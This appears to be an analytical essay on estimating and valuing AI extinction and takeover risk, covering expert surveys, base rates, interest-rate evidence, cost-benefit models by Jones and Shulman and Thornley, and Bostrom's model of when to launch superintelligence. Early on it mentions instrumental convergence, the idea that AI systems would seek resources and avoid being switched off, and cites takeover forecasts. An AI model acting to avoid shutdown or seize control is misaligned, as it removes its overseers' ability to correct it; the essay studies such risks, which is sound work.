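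The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models generalise unreliably beyond their training data, so larger versions will not by themselves become generally intelligent. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano cites hundreds of new mathematical results from AI in about a month, which are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this argument. METR's results on open-ended tasks fit a weaker form, in which progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. Neither set of results affects Marcus's separate argument that extinction is much less likely than lesser catastrophes because people are resourceful and live all over the planet.

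Some of the disagreement has little to do with recent evidence. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. Experts can have good reasons to reject this argument, but most of those surveyed had not heard of it by its usual name.

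### How do people arrive at these numbers?

Most survey answers are judgements, and small changes in wording can change them enormously. In a 2023 survey, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, according to an edit to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025). People seem to have no stable number in mind, so the answer format influences the one they give.

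Even specialists have this problem. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to automate every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, declined to answer a question from the forecasting platform Metaculus about how long the step from "weak" AGI to superintelligence would take, because he worried that the answer depended on details of the definitions.

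A base rate is more disciplined, but it needs past cases, and neither an AI transition nor human extinction has happened. Laplace's rule of succession can still give an estimate. If something hasn't happened in *n* attempts, the rule puts the chance that it happens on the next at 1/(*n* + 2). Counting each year since AI research began in 1956 as a failed attempt gives a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next year. Counting only from 2012, when modern neural networks took off, gives 6%. The rule gives no basis for choosing between these starting dates. For extinction, our survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe the record if humans had died out.

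If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, or by autumn 2028. If each doubling takes seven months, it will reach that length in the middle of 2030. The economic effect of a 2,000-hour horizon is harder to estimate. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so a small rise in a score could reflect a huge gain in real ability or hardly any.

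The trend may also change pace. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop in AI research into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first link. They changed his view of the second only a little, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. He therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks a runaway acceleration is far from inevitable.

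Finally, a forecaster can split an outcome into steps and multiply their probabilities. Shlegeris puts the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance that AI takes over in the next decade and that the takeover leads to extinction. On the same assumption, Christiano's 10% for the next year would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction.

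Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step toward extinction needs its own evidence. If an AI system broke into a power grid, that would be evidence that serious harm is possible, but not that nobody could stop the system or that no humans would survive. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

Splitting the problem into steps helps people see where they disagree, but the result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Six steps with a 50% chance each give 1.6%, while six steps at 80% give 26%. A long list of steps can also make almost anything look improbable, especially if the forecaster forgets that later steps become more likely once earlier ones happen, or that there are other routes to the same disaster.

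### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to test whether investors expect AI to cause human extinction or an economic boom soon. The test doesn't rely on asking anyone for a probability. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. People who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will do them less good later. If investors expected either outcome, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract their money, so long-term real rates should be high.

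The Ramsey rule expresses this if we add the yearly extinction hazard *h*:

r = δ + h + ηg

Long-term real interest rates were low in January 2023, from which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either an AI transition was not close or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since then, but even the 2% real yield on long-dated British bonds in June 2026 is well below the level that a widely expected transition would imply.

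How much this rules out depends on how confident investors would have to be. With Freeman and Groom's curvature of 1.25 and no pure time preference, their growth forecast implies a rate of about 1.9% on a 30-year bond. If investors were certain that growth would average 10% instead, the rate should be 12.5%. If they thought the two outcomes equally likely, it should be only about 4%, because a safe bond is most valuable if growth stays slow, so that outcome counts for more in the average. If they gave the boom a 10% chance, the rate should be 2.2%.

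The risk of extinction also has little effect on interest rates unless it is very high. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a transition every ten years until it happens, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone. That adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the rate on a 30-year bond. Freeman and Groom think that fear of ordinary economic disasters lowers rates by half a percentage point, which is enough to hide an effect of this size. Today's rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't put the chance of a boom at 50%, but we can't tell from them whether investors put it at 10% or zero.

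The test also measures only what investors believe. Someone who disagrees with them can bet on higher rates, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. Even if everyone expected a transition, rates might not rise, because workers who feared losing their jobs to AI might save more. Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as heavy government borrowing.

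### From a forecast to a yearly hazard

An analyst must convert any of these forecasts into a yearly hazard before using it in the survival formula. If the chance of an event within *n* years is *P*, the constant yearly hazard is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/n). For a 50% chance within ten years, this is 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7% a year. This is higher than the 5% from dividing 50% by ten, because each year's hazard applies only if the event hasn't already happened.

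| Forecast | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|
| AGI: 50% by 2033 (safety leaders) | 9.4% |
| AGI: about 20% by 2039 (expert panel) | 1.7% |
| AI takeover: 50% in three years without proactive steps (Christiano) | 21% |
| Human extinction from AI: 10% in ten years (Hubinger's lower limit) | 1.0% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: 25% by 2100 (safety leaders) | 0.4% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people: 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid (expert panel) | 0.14% |

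Assuming a constant hazard is convenient but often unrealistic. The expert panel's answers imply that the yearly chance of AGI rises from 1.7% before 2039 to about 2.6% in the 2040s. The safety leaders' constant rate of 0.4% a year is probably even more misleading, because most of them expect AGI in the 2030s. If all of their 25% risk fell within the next twenty years, the hazard would be 1.4% a year for that period and close to zero afterwards.

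### Averaging forecasters who disagree a hundredfold

If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is 5.05%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1%. A funder who switches from one mean to the other changes the expected value of preventing extinction by a factor of about five, even though the evidence about AI is the same.

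| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| One at 10%, one at 0.1% | 5.05% | 1% |
| One at 10%, nine at 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| One at 37%, one at about 1 in a million | 18.5% | 0.06% |

The last row uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of real answers about the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, after a commenter on the safety leaders' survey left out seven people who answered exactly zero. Leaving them out makes little difference to the arithmetic mean, but including even one would make the geometric mean zero. However, a single very high answer can account for most of the arithmetic mean.

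Whether to use the arithmetic or geometric mean depends on why the forecasters disagree. If a funder thinks each forecaster is equally likely to have the correct probability, the arithmetic mean is right, for the same reason that an analyst should average the chances of survival when the hazard is uncertain. If the forecasters are all making noisy guesses at the same number, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is a better estimate. Forecasts of extinction probably differ for both reasons, so a careful funder would calculate both means and see whether the ranking of projects changes.

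Averaging forecasters' estimates for each step separately can cause a further error. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of a transition and a 50% chance that it ends in extinction, while another gives 20% and 1%. Their overall estimates of extinction are 40% and 0.2%, which average about 20%. Averaging each step first gives 50% and 25.5%, which multiply to only about 13%. The safety leaders' answers show a weak pattern of this kind, since those who gave earlier dates for AGI tended to give higher estimates of the risk. Calculating each forecaster's overall probability before averaging avoids this error.

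## Is reducing extinction risk worth the cost to people alive today?

Even a government that ignored everyone not yet born would have a strong reason to prevent human extinction, because extinction would kill all of its citizens. Economists' standard way to value this protection is to observe what people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, then apply the same price to a risk that threatens everyone.

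### What is a 1% risk of death worth?

Suppose 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 of annual pay for a safer job, which lowers their risk of dying that year by 1 in 10,000. Together they give up $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. This $10 million per death averted is called the value of a statistical life. It is inferred from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, so it doesn't measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

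*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, in *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025) explains that American agencies mostly infer the value of a statistical life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

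If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. That is more than a year's GDP per head, about $85,000, but it protects the whole of a person's remaining life. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per head. This is an upper limit, because it is the value of removing the entire risk.

The judge Richard Posner reasoned this way in 2004 and put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. Jason Matheny took a similar approach in a 2007 article on reducing extinction risk, but he also counted future lives.

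### How much would Jones spend on AI safety?

Jones applies the sum to AI and adds an estimate of what the money would achieve. In his model, people spend part of their income on safety before a single moment of danger. They should keep spending until another dollar would do them as much good in ordinary consumption as it does by protecting the rest of their lives. This gives

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

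where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure and takes the risk to be 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

The full model assumes diminishing returns to spending instead of fixed effectiveness. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The table shows the share of GDP that Jones finds it best to spend each year before the danger arrives.

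| Assumption | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives in twenty years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain numbers. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, generally because the risk was small and the money achieved little. If the other baseline assumptions stay the same, it falls to zero when either the risk is assumed to be 0.1% or spending is assumed to be five times less effective.

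These percentages are hard to reconcile with the basic cost-benefit calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or roughly $134,000 per person, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000 per person.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. It measures income in ten-year periods but values a life at 180, a figure in years of consumption. In ten-year periods, the figure should be 18. Correcting this has the same effect on the baseline result as dividing the risk by ten. The model then supports spending 15.8% of GDP against a 10% risk and 8.3% against a 5% risk, but nothing against a 1% risk. The simple formula still holds if the 1.8% of GDP is a single payment, not a yearly one.

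Spending nothing on a 1% risk of extinction follows from Jones's assumption that money does little to reduce it. If spending $85,000 a person lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, and that reduction is worth only $25,000, the spending isn't worthwhile. It can be worthwhile if money is assumed to reduce the risk more effectively. Jones said in a talk in August 2025 that $100 billion a year would be straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is about $3,000 per American, which is worth spending if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 points to be worthwhile.

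### How discounting and delay weaken the case

Jones multiplies the value of surviving the danger by 0.99 for each year until it arrives, which leaves 90% after ten years. A factor of 0.95 would leave 60%, so a person who would pay $100,000 to avoid an immediate 1% risk would pay about $60,000 to avoid the same risk ten years away. Using 0.95 in Jones's equation lowers the result from 15.8% to about 11.4%.

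That change is modest compared with the effect of discounting on the longtermist sum. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% a year removes about four-fifths of the present value of an endless, unchanging future. A present person's remaining life lasts only a few decades, and the $10 million already reflects how much people care about their own later years.

The date of the danger matters more. Jones assumes that a typical 40-year-old has forty years left to live, so a catastrophe in ten years would take away thirty of them, and one in thirty years would take away ten. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, preventing the later catastrophe is worth about 5% of the original $10 million. Someone who counts only people alive today therefore has much more reason to pay for AI safety if the transition comes in the 2030s than in the 2050s.

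### Which precautions pass a government's test?

Shulman and Thornley consider particular measures against nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century, which are 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% risk. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% a decade.

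If such an event kills five of every nine people, each American has about a 1.03% chance of dying in one this decade. Some will die of other causes first, which lowers the chance to about 1%. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

This estimate treats Ord's figures as chances of mass death, but an AI system could permanently take control without killing five billion people. It also spreads the risk evenly over the century. Shulman and Thornley accept that the worst danger may be more than a decade away, although people may also be better prepared by then.

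Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government develop better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics. It would also set up a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, which would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. The government would also take nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, keep AI out of nuclear command systems, and spend up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect these precautions together to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that period by at least 0.1 percentage points.

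A cut of that size lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit all arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, the present value is $646 billion. About 80% of that would go to Americans who are already alive, and their $517 billion share alone exceeds the cost.

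| Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Smallest cut worth $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
| $7 million | 3% | $945 billion | 0.042 points |
| $11.8 million | 7% | $1.1 trillion | 0.037 points |
| $11.8 million | 3% | $1.6 trillion | 0.025 points |

The choice of discount rate changes the value by less than half, but the guess about how well the precautions work could change it much more. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower a 1% risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, so the precautions would cost more than they are worth in every row of the table. Shulman and Thornley expect the same money to reduce risk by at least twenty times as much, though they start from a somewhat larger risk.

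They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one. They claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. On their own estimate of the risk, that means preventing about one catastrophe in eighteen, which seems plausible but is still a guess. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 percentage points would mean preventing more than one in four, which I find much harder to believe.

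The pandemic measures have better support because they would also help against ordinary pandemics. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that costly has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The measures cost slightly less than that, so they could pay for themselves even if no pandemic ever threatened humanity's survival.

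The AI measures have no such track record, but they are cheap. With a life valued at $7 million and a 7% discount rate, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

### Could faster growth make up for the danger?

If AI also brings great wealth, people might accept some risk to get it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much. In their model, a planner acting for humanity chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an economy run by AI that grows at 30% a year, with some chance that the AI kills everyone at once. With a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts a chance of extinction of up to 0.28%. Lowering risk aversion to 1 raises the limit to 45%.

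Risk aversion here is the curvature from the Ramsey rule. When it is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise a person's welfare past a fixed ceiling. At 1.5, yearly welfare is 2 × (1 − 1/√C), where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is worth nothing, so the ceiling is 2. A boom can add little to the welfare of someone already close to the ceiling, while extinction would remove almost all the welfare a person can have.

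The result therefore depends on how close to the ceiling people already are. Growiec and Prettner's figures match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, that level is $1 a year. If it were $500 a year, the planner would accept a risk of about 6%, more than twenty times the published 0.28%. I trust the general conclusion that sharply diminishing returns make people cautious more than I trust the 0.28% figure.

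Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if nobody could stop AI development. Even with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so giving up 87.5% means reaching each later level of consumption about seven years late. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what people would give up from their present incomes.

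Discounting has a large effect when extinction comes later. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for the boom, as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. At a discount rate of 0.2%, it would have to come at least about 3,570 years after. The planner cares about later generations, but at 3% about 90% of the weight falls on the next 77 years, so the result is close to what people alive today would choose for themselves.

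### Is extinction only as bad as eight billion separate deaths?

Workers' wages show what people will pay to avoid a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000. Applying the same price to much larger risks soon gives amounts that people could not pay. At $10 million a life, avoiding the 25% risk in the median answer from the AI safety leaders would be worth $2.5 million a person, which is more than forty years of average American consumption. Jones's full model partly corrects for this because it assumes that each further sacrifice hurts more as people have less left to spend.

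Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether societies value preventing extinction as highly as the sum of individual lives. She uses asteroid defence as a test. After 2015, the United States developed the ability to deflect an asteroid, at a cost she generously puts at $3 billion. By her rough estimate, this lowered the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life ten years from now.

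Chevalier's comparison is weaker evidence of low concern than it seems. If a country buys protection for $0.75 million a life, the protection may simply have been cheap. The low price shows a low valuation only if the country could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to, so she has to assume constant returns. She also suggests that the public may find such small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

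Another of her explanations is that a country pays the full cost of preventing extinction but receives only part of the benefit. Other countries can leave the work to the United States, or even take more risks with AI to get ahead. Shulman and Thornley see the same problem as a reason to share costs. A $1 trillion project that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points fails their most cautious test if the United States pays for it alone, but it could be well worth funding for a group of countries.

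Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that a government can buy AI safety separately from AI development. Vaccines have a clear price, but most proposals for making AI safer also change how companies develop it. Their cost would therefore include any benefits that people lose or get later as a result, which don't appear in a safety budget. He also points out that AI could cause a disaster without killing anyone, for example by concentrating political power, and the value of a statistical life doesn't measure that kind of harm.

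### Why not ask voters to protect future generations?

Shulman and Thornley sympathise with longtermism but don't think democratic governments should base policy on it. If the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice now is worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that took this seriously might pay scientists not to develop slightly risky technologies, or keep people permanently in sealed underground colonies. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would remove it from office.

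They make the same complaint about Matheny's method, which counts future lives as a benefit and then applies the cost limits governments use for ordinary health spending. A government that funded everything that passed this test would spend far more than most citizens would accept.

Shulman and Thornley think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of what longtermists want, because the best precautions come first and make later ones less useful. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of destroying civilisation if it does. The overall risk to civilisation is then 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of spread lower that risk by 0.5 percentage points. An early-warning system that then halves the chance that a spreading pathogen destroys civilisation lowers the risk by only another 0.25 points.

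This is a good argument about measures that protect both present and future people. It doesn't apply to refuges, which are shelters where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Suppose a refuge costs $10 billion, holds 10,000 people and has a 1% chance of saving them. It would save an expected 100 lives at $100 million each, far above any value US agencies use for saving a life. The reason to build it is the future that the survivors would make possible.

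Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The US Department of Justice set a precedent by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

Nobody knows whether Americans would pay even $5. In one survey, the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad, compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. But the respondents didn't have to pay anything, and funding the refuge in the example would take about six years of $5 payments.

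### Does passing the test put extinction ahead of malaria?

A project can be a good use of a government's money without being the best use of a charity's. In its test, the US government values each American life at $7 million or more, whereas the foundation in the opening example wants to save as many people as it can, wherever they live.

If spending Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 per life. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life. Bednets save a life for about $4,000. Counting only people alive today, the foundation's $10 million would save 125 to 625 lives if spent on a share of these precautions, and 2,500 if spent on bednets.

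Individual precautions could be much more cost-effective than the average. The $10 billion for AI safety and governance would match bednets in expected lives saved per dollar if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.05 percentage points. That means cutting the risk by a twentieth if it is about 1% this decade, as Ord's estimate implies, or by one two-hundredth if it is 10%.

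## Does discounting favour an earlier or a later AI transition?

Apart from any gain in income, people alive today have a reason to accept some risk from AI, because they will all die eventually and a capable enough AI might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Waiting may make superintelligence safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. Discounting can make the best date for building it later or earlier, depending on how much better life would be afterwards.

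In the paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters only through its effect on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In practice he counts only people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, his argument rested almost entirely on future lives.

### When does launching beat never launching?

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence, if it succeeds, cures ageing and holds everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people could expect to live another 1,400 years.

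Suppose launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, and life expectancy is 1,400 years if the launch succeeds. Life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds the 40 years expected without a launch if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

These limits give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. To add discounting, let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). A person with a constant risk *m* can expect 1/*m* more years, and discounting at a rate δ shrinks their total weight to 1/(*m* + δ). If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after, launching is better than never launching when

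x < 1 − (q₀/q₁) × (m₁ + δ)/(m₀ + δ)

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years count as 18 and the 1,400 years as 33. Success then multiplies the value of a person's remaining life by about 1.8 instead of 35, and the limit falls from 97% to 44%. If life after success is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72%.

| Discount rate | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, twice as good | 60 years | 60 years, twice as good |
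|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 90% | 28% | 64% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 21% | 60% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 15% | 58% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 11% | 56% |

The discount rate here covers only pure time preference, because the formula already includes the chance of dying. A rate of 3% is high compared with the median answer of 0.5% from discounting experts surveyed in 2018. But those experts were choosing a rate for society, and Sidgwick's impartiality argument has less force against someone who cares less about the ninth century of their own life than about next year.

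At a 3% discount rate, it also hardly matters how long people are assumed to live, since even immortality would raise the limit only from 44% to 45%. One reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, complained that 1,400 years looked arbitrary and that a million or a billion would have favoured launching even more. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily.

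### How long is it worth waiting?

The choice is usually about when to launch AI, rather than whether to. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by five percentage points, which far outweighs the 2.5% who die in that year. If the risk is only 10%, the same wait lowers it by one point, which doesn't outweigh those deaths, so launching at once is better.

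Leaving quality of life aside, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + δ + r)

where *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. For a tenth a year, *r* is about 0.105, and without discounting *p*\* is 18.6%. Starting from a risk of 50%, it takes 9.4 years to get there, but starting from 20%, it takes only eight months.

The table gives the best wait when the risk starts at 50%.

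| Share of risk removed each year | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, life twice as good | 3%, life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |
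| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If safety work removes 0.1% of the risk each year, waiting a year lowers a 50% risk by only 0.05 percentage points, while 2.5% of people die. If it removes 90%, waiting a year cuts the risk to 5%, and further delay soon gains little. The longest waits are justified when safety improves slowly but still fast enough to save more people than die during the delay.

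The 142-year wait in the second column is close to "never" for the people it is meant to benefit, because with 2.5% dying each year, about 97% of them would be dead by then.

Someone who repeats the calculation a year later gets a wait that is a year shorter, because *p*\* stays the same from year to year while the actual risk falls towards it. If safety did not improve, the launch would be postponed forever, because people alive next year will also have about 40 years left and would want the same delay. Bostrom notes that a planner whose discount rate is steepest for the next few days may still decide "not today" each time the launch date arrives.

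### Why discounting can work in either direction

A failed AI launch takes away the next few decades of ordinary life, while a successful one mostly adds years of life in later centuries. Discounting reduces the value of those later years much more than the value of the next few decades. If only length of life matters, a person who discounts the future more heavily should therefore be more careful and wait longer to launch.

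If a successful launch makes life much better, some of the benefit starts immediately, so each year of waiting means giving up a much better year for an ordinary one. An impatient person gives that loss more weight. The table shows the best waiting time in years, using the same model.

| Case | 0% | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year: same quality | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
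| Same, but life twice as good | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Same, but life ten times as good | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year: same quality | 14.3 | 49.7 | 75.8 | 102.5 |
| Same, but life twice as good | 12.9 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 31.4 |

Bostrom says only that the improvement in quality must be large enough for discounting to bring the launch forward. His formulas imply an exact tipping point, which is when life afterwards is better by a factor of

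1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the factor is 1.23, so life needs to be only about a quarter better. If it removes 1%, the factor is 3.4, which is why discounting still delays the launch in the last row. The factor is higher when progress is slow because it then makes sense to launch while the risk is still high, so people are more likely to lose the near decades, whose value discounting barely reduces.

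Whether discounting favours an earlier transition therefore depends on how much life would improve and how fast safety research reduces the risk, neither of which anyone has measured well. If the risk is 25%, the median estimate among AI safety leaders, and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait is 2.8 years without discounting and 4.8 years at a 3% discount rate. If life would also become twice as good, the best wait at 3% is about six weeks.

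### What if people dislike gambling with their lives?

So far, a 50% chance of 80 more years has been worth the same as a certain 40. Bostrom doubts that many people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore adds risk aversion over remaining years of life, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from research on how people value their health. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 44% to 35% at a 3% discount rate, and from 72% to 61% if life after launch is also twice as good. With a 50% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, it lengthens the best wait in the twice-as-good case from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

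This is a mild form of caution, so Bostrom's results for risk aversion cover only the low end of the possible range. Someone with that curvature would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. If most people would refuse a gamble anywhere near that bad, the waits in his tables are too short for them. At a curvature of 1 or more, his formula assigns a value of minus infinity to a launch today that might kill everyone, because it might leave people with no further years.

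The curvature of the utility function matters even more when the benefit is money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year it runs. A planner decides how long to run it before switching it off for good.

With a curvature of 1, each year of growth adds 0.1 to everyone's yearly welfare, which starts at 6 on the same scale. The expected loss from the 1% risk is 0.06 in the first year, so the gamble is worthwhile. As people get richer, they have more to lose. After 40 years welfare reaches 10 and the expected loss equals the gain of 0.1, so the planner should stop. By then people would be about 55 times as rich, if they had survived, and the chance that everyone had died would be about one in three. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 0.12 from the start, and the planner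 should never run the AI.

With a curvature of 2, extra income soon adds so little that the planner should stop after about four and a half years, by which point the total risk is about 4%. Growiec and Prettner's planner was similarly reluctant to accept extinction risk in exchange for a boom.

According to Bostrom's summary of Jones's results, the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does for someone who is already rich. In the threshold formula above, halving the yearly risk of death from 2.5% to 1.25% would justify a one-off extinction risk of up to 23% at a 3% discount rate, even if nobody became richer or healthier. Economists who consider only the value of growth may therefore leave out the largest benefit to people alive today.

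### Should developers hurry first and pause later?

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow as the easy problems run out.

In one of his scenarios, such a system is ready today. Safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. A starting risk of 50% falls to 35% after 3.6 months and 26% after 1.3 years, but takes another five years to reach 20%. With his usual settings (a 3% discount rate, mild risk aversion and life twice as good), the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

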